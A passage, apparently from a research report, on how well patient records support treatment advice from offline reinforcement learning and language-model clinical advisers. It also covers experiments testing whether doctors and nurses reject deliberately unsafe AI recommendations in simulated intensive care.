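Choosing treatments at random appears to save nearly everyone, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The table also shows that limiting a policy to common treatments is not always enough to make its estimate reliable. Choosing whichever of three common treatments had the best outcome reduced the effective sample size to 7, because few patients received the chosen treatment at every step.

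Two of the four reinforcement learning methods, batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning, are designed to avoid actions that are rare in the log. Their effective sample sizes were still only 19 and 7, so such methods discourage unsupported advice but do not necessarily prevent it.

The worked example shows how a penalty can fail. Suppose estimated survival is 90% with A, 93% with B and 100% with C, and the algorithm subtracts 20/√n percentage points for an action with n cases. The adjusted figures are 88.4, 90.0 and 91.1, so C still ranks first with only five cases. If the penalty is 30/√n, the figures are 87.6, 88.5 and 86.6, and B ranks first. The advice therefore depends on the penalty size the developer chooses, and the doctor who receives it cannot see that the choice was close. A penalty during learning does not replace a flag when the system gives advice.

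### Warning, offering alternatives or deferring

When the records include many similar patients but few or none who received the advised treatment, the system can attach a warning or recommend an alternative that the records support. The warning would be more useful if it showed the counts, because "5 of 200 similar patients received this treatment" is easier to judge than "low confidence". When the records include few or no similar patients, the alternatives are no better supported than the original advice, so the system should defer to the doctor and give no recommendation.

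A system can also defer to clinicians when the choice seems to make little difference. Lee and colleagues developed a policy that does this for loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the urine. They used 36,570 hospitalizations of adults at Michigan Medicine who needed extra oxygen, and sorted patient-days into 60 groups. In 36 groups, giving or withholding the drug had nearly the same estimated value, so the policy deferred. It recommended what most clinicians did in 22 groups and the less common choice in only 2.

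The researchers' main practical reason for deferring is alert fatigue, in which doctors who see many unhelpful alerts begin to ignore all of them. Deferring also made the policy much easier to evaluate. When they removed this step, every resulting policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data.

As a rough calculation, if doctors have a 75% chance of agreeing with the advice on each of eight days, only 10% of patients receive the advised treatment throughout. If the policy defers on 60% of those days, doctors can disagree on only about 3.2 of them, and the share rises to 40%.

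The system should show one message when two treatments are nearly equivalent and another when the records contain too few cases to compare them. "Either choice is reasonable" is useful advice if hundreds of patients received each treatment. If only five received one of them, a small estimated difference may just mean that there is too little data to tell which is better. Developers should check that the records support a comparison before declaring two actions equivalent.

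In the two groups where the policy disagreed with most clinicians, it recommended diuretics for everyone. Clinicians had given them on 34% and 35% of days, more than 1,000 patient-days in the test data, so no support flag would have appeared. Among hospitalizations that included such days, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. But these patients tended to have mild kidney impairment, and clinicians may have withheld diuretics from those who looked least able to tolerate them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding may remain.

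### Language-model advisers that start from logged actions

Some recent systems use a language model to imitate clinicians, in order to keep their advice close to the records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to predict which of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs clinicians would give. Their adviser, R-LLMC, draws eight proposals from this model, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the highest estimated value. It picks from the proposals on which two value estimates roughly agree, or from all eight if none passes that test.

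Even when proposals are drawn from common practice, the system can select a rare action more often than clinicians did. In the worked example, suppose the language model gives C its true share of 2.5% and the value model ranks it highest. C is then chosen if it appears at least once in eight draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%. That is about seven times as often as clinicians chose it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this design does not guarantee that the log covers every selected action.

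On 500 test patients, the adviser's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where survival counts as +1 and death as −1. If accurate, this would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where only 15 per 100 died. But the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The confidence interval is therefore much too narrow, and the researchers caution against reading the result as a change in mortality.

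They also report how many importance sampling ratios they had to cap because the adviser's probability for the recorded action was more than 20 times higher or lower than the clinicians':

| Policy | Ratios capped | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical imitation of clinicians | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| R-LLMC | 47% | 1.9 |
| Language model without training on clinicians' choices | 89% | 2.1 |
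| Highest estimated value among all 25 actions | 92% | 1.1 |

Drawing proposals from clinicians' habits, rather than choosing freely by estimated value, roughly halved the share of capped ratios. But even plain imitation had an effective sample size of only 2.5, because small differences from the estimated behavior policy multiply over about ten decisions per patient. A low effective sample size for whole courses of treatment therefore doesn't show that any particular recommendation was unusual.

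A ratio can be capped even when the records support the recommendation. If an adviser always recommended B in the worked example, 155 of the 200 ratios would be zero and therefore capped, although 45 cases support B. A support flag therefore has to be based on the advised action itself.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, the researchers blended each policy with the local clinicians' habits until no action was more than 20 times as likely, or less than a twentieth as likely, as it was under those habits alone. They also required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients used to tune the blend. The adviser's advantage was 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172), no longer distinguishable from zero. The limit may not be the only cause of this change, because the hospital also had different patients and a smaller set of actions.

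*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role, encoding short descriptions of the patient's condition, while another model chooses the treatment. During training, that second model can learn from its own preferred action and from alternatives within two dose levels of what the clinician gave, if a forecasting model is sufficiently certain about the result. But each of the two drugs has only five dose levels, so if the clinician gave the middle dose of both, the limit allows all 25 combinations. Even a nearby dose may be one that doctors never gave to such patients.

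Wu and colleagues report that 4.84% of the system's choices fell outside the logged behavior. This overall rate is lower than the rate for each of the three severity groups (4.87%, 4.93% and 5.17%), which is impossible if all four rates use the same cutoff. The system's first choice matched the clinician's in 47% of cases.

### Where support flags fall short

Common actions can be wrong. In the hospital from the first worked example, always choosing the most common action for each group would mean treating all the high-risk patients and none of the ordinary ones, which would reduce deaths from 169 to 150. Treating everyone would reduce deaths to 90. A minimum count of 10 would allow this, because 100 ordinary patients were treated, but a rule that allows only the most common action would not. Matsson and colleagues accept that their policies may not be the best available, but argue that being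 able to evaluate them justifies this limitation.

Support does not remove confounding either. The same hospital's disastrous advice to withhold treatment from most high-risk patients would have met every minimum in the ECMO study, because doctors had left 100 such patients untreated. The advice would have escaped a flag even if those 100 had been the patients who looked healthiest, so that the log understated the danger.

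Averages can hide groups of patients for whom the advice has little support. Suppose 10 of the 200 similar patients in the worked example had failing kidneys, and all 45 who received B had healthy ones. The count for B would look reassuring, but it would include no evidence about B for someone with kidney failure. In ClinSDT, agreement with clinicians was lowest among the least severely ill patients, at 40%. That group also had the most surprising result. Over ten steps, the system predicted that severity would improve by 10.8 points, while every other method predicted that it would worsen by at least 5.6. The group had only 138 patients, and each method was scored by its own forecasting model.

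Developers can find such groups by training a small, readable decision tree to predict where the model of clinicians' behavior is wrong. In their earlier ECMO study, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues found that TabPFN's errors about oxygen concentration clustered in hours when the concentration was above 36% and had changed little. Developers could apply the same method to a system's advice and report how well the records support it in each branch of the tree.

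Strict limits also prevent improvement, because if every doctor avoids a good treatment, the records contain no cases of it and a support rule will never recommend it. Worst-case extrapolation, as in the pretrial example, can sometimes justify a small change without direct evidence. Otherwise someone has to try the treatment, preferably in a trial. A flag that keeps appearing for the same promising action could help researchers decide what to test.

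Finally, the counts change once doctors follow the advice. With a minimum of 10, the system in the worked example recommends B for 97.5% of patients. If doctors comply, about 195 of the next 200 similar patients will receive B, about 5 will receive C and none will receive A. A system retrained only on the new records would flag A, previously standard practice, and treat B's popularity as independent evidence of doctors' judgment. Developers can avoid this by keeping the older records and marking which decisions followed advice. Even then, the evidence about A will become outdated unless some patients continue to receive it.

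## Simulated intensive care: whether doctors reject unsafe advice

Many advisory systems have no support flag, and their developers rely on the operator to catch bad advice. The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight for high-risk uses such as health care. Experiments that gave doctors and nurses deliberately wrong advice have produced very different results.

### The mannequin experiment

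The most realistic of these experiments took place in a simulated intensive care room in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care doctors to each assess six patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Three of the research team had also worked on the AI Clinician.

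For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, but they told the doctors that the recommendations came from an AI that had done well on old records and that nobody had tested on new patients.

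Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both drugs, such as a sharp increase in norepinephrine for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. When the researchers piloted the cases on other doctors, agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings was 93%.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). They would have allowed the other 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. In about seven of those 13 cases, the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have prevented the error.

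Counting those requests for a second opinion brings the figure for unsafe advice to 92%. The paper's abstract compares this with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% leaves out such requests. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 36% of cases after safe advice, so the matching figure must be at least 36%. They had also asked for one in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so some of the requests counted as catching an error would have happened anyway.

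A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, and doctors stopped the same percentages of unsafe and safe recommendations as in the experiment, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Some of those 284 would be reasonable disagreements, since doctors' own first doses varied widely for the same patient. But if the system recommended a better treatment than current practice, stopping this many safe recommendations would lose much of the benefit.

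Doctors can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the change in a doctor's dose divided by the gap between the doctor's first dose and the recommended one. A doctor who moves from 0.10 to 0.18 after advice to give 0.50 scores 0.2. The average score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Unsafe recommendations were often much further from the doctor's own dose, so the same score could mean a larger change. Norepinephrine doses shifted on average by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml an hour compared with 80 after safe advice.

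Pressure from a colleague made little difference. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice.

### What doctors looked at, and whether explanations helped

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed where those 19 looked in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Before the advice appeared, the doctors could consult the chart, the handover note, the monitor and the mannequin. Afterwards, their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times if the advice was unsafe and 704 times if it was safe. They did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. Festor and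 colleagues take this as a sign that doctors did not investigate why the advice might be wrong. The doctors may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and settled on a dose.

The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three training cases that most influenced the advice. Doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but 19 doctors were too few to rule out a real difference.

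For a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but could not test whether a good explanation would expose a bad recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues cite two studies with discouraging results on that question. In one, adding an explanation made advice more influential with non-clinicians, however good or bad the explanation was. In the other, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice about psychiatric drugs.

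Doctors gave the explanations as a whole an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4, but the training cases got only 1.4. Of the four explanations, the training cases come closest to showing doctors the records behind the advice, so their low rating suggests that doctors may not find support flags useful. The format may have lowered the rating, because it was heavy on text and did not show how many similar patients had received the treatment. The ratings were unrelated to how much doctors had looked at each explanation.

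### Doctors who trusted a wrong label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that doctors resisted AI errors much less. They recruited the doctors through an online survey platform and relied on them to report their profession truthfully. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

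The patients' labels had no effect on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect and 70% recovered either way. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. The overall recovery rates below are calculated from the shares of patients treated.

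| Drug | AI's label | Share treated | Overall recovery | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 65% | 70 | 50 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 48% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 70% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 70% | 47 | 0 |

The label had a large effect. Treatment differed between the two labels by 0.91 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second, and ratings differed by about 0.7 in both. Doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more.

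In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the false label look true. They gave the effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare "highly sensitive" patients with the others separately among the treated and the untreated. But a typical doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. The same lack of support, meaning too few examples of the less common choice, makes hospital logs hard to learn from.

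That excuse is weaker in the second experiment. A typical doctor saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. Chance would have made the drug look somewhat effective to some doctors, but it cannot explain average ratings of 47 and 68. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many doctors simply reported how often treated patients recovered.

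### Nurses and misleading predictions

In the Vinas experiments, doctors knew only a patient's label before deciding. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University showed their participants vital signs and laboratory results from ten past intensive care cases. The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They did this without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes pointing out relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

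The researchers' AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the prediction was most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when it was most misleading. Performance here means how well participants' concern ratings distinguished emergencies from other cases. For example, if they rated emergencies 4 points higher on average without AI, a 100% decline would erase that gap. With a 120% decline, they would rate emergencies 0.8 points *lower* than other cases.

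Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data highlighted in the notes did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". The algorithm also performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so its misleading predictions made them worse at judgments they could already make.

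### Why the results differ

The errors in the London experiment were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of them that doctors stopped. An intensive care doctor can recognize a wildly wrong dose at once, whereas a wrong label such as "highly sensitive" doesn't look wrong.

But large errors are not always easier to catch. At Ohio State, the most misleading predictions did the most damage. A likelier explanation is that operators catch errors when they have their own judgment to compare with the advice. The London doctors had to choose a dose before seeing the recommendation, and the researchers then asked them directly whether they would stop the recommended dose. The doctors in the Vinas experiments saw the label first, as users of most real systems would. None of these experiments compared the two orders, so this explanation is a guess, but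 asking operators for their own decision first would be easy to try.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, among nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions, those with more clinical training were less misled by persuasive wrong explanations.

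The Ohio State participants were mostly undergraduates, which may account for part of their poor results. A lack of expertise can't explain the Vinas results in the same way, because medical knowledge is of little use with an invented disease. Training in AI does not remove the problem. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those given answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct answers.

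Time pressure could matter a great deal, but none of the three main experiments measured its effect. The London doctors worked without time pressure or the interruptions of a real ward, and took about five minutes per patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and haste makes checking harder. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of advice in medical emergencies, twelve participants ignored the recommendations, but one surgical trainee worried about being afraid to contradict the AI "in real-time".

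The London doctors performed better even though they never learned what happened to their patients, so feedback does not explain the difference. The doctors in the Vinas experiments learned the outcome after every decision and still misjudged the drug. Feedback in a real hospital is slower and noisier, so operators are unlikely to discover a system's errors just by using it.

### What this implies for support flags

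None of these experiments tested a support flag. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an online test of other warnings, in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Those warnings concern a language model's general reliability or its confidence in its own words, not how many past cases support a treatment.

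The London results suggest that a flag would partly duplicate what doctors already do, because it detects advice far outside normal practice, which experienced doctors tend to reject anyway. A flag could add more when a treatment is common in general but rare for patients like the one being treated, or when the doctor is junior. It would not catch advice that is common but wrong because of confounding. Such advice would also look normal to the doctor, and the absence of a flag might reassure them.

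How a warning is displayed probably matters. A small note beside a bold recommendation could be as ineffective as the notes at Ohio State. When the records contain very few similar cases, it may therefore be safer to withhold the recommendation so that the suggested dose cannot influence the doctor. The evidence on whether showing the number of similar cases would help is only indirect. In another experiment that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Doctors can check a case count, as they can a source, but nobody has shown that it has the same effect.

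Frequent flags would cause alert fatigue. If a system flags 200 of 1,000 recommendations and catches eight of the ten that are harmful, the other 192 flags are on harmless advice. The experiments were too short to reveal this fatigue, with six patients per doctor in London and ten cases per participant at Ohio State. Warnings can also do harm for other reasons. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that performed well on old records but worsened patients' outcomes in use.

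A direct test could repeat the London experiment and show the flag to a random half of the doctors. It would need to include good advice that is rare in the records and bad advice that is common, because if all the unusual advice were dangerous, a flag that made doctors reject everything unusual would look successful. It would also need more doctors. To reliably detect a rise from 83% to 93% in the share of unsafe advice stopped, it would need about 320 unsafe recommendations, or 160 doctors with two each. Subtler errors would be a better test, since doctors already catch most of the extreme ones without help.
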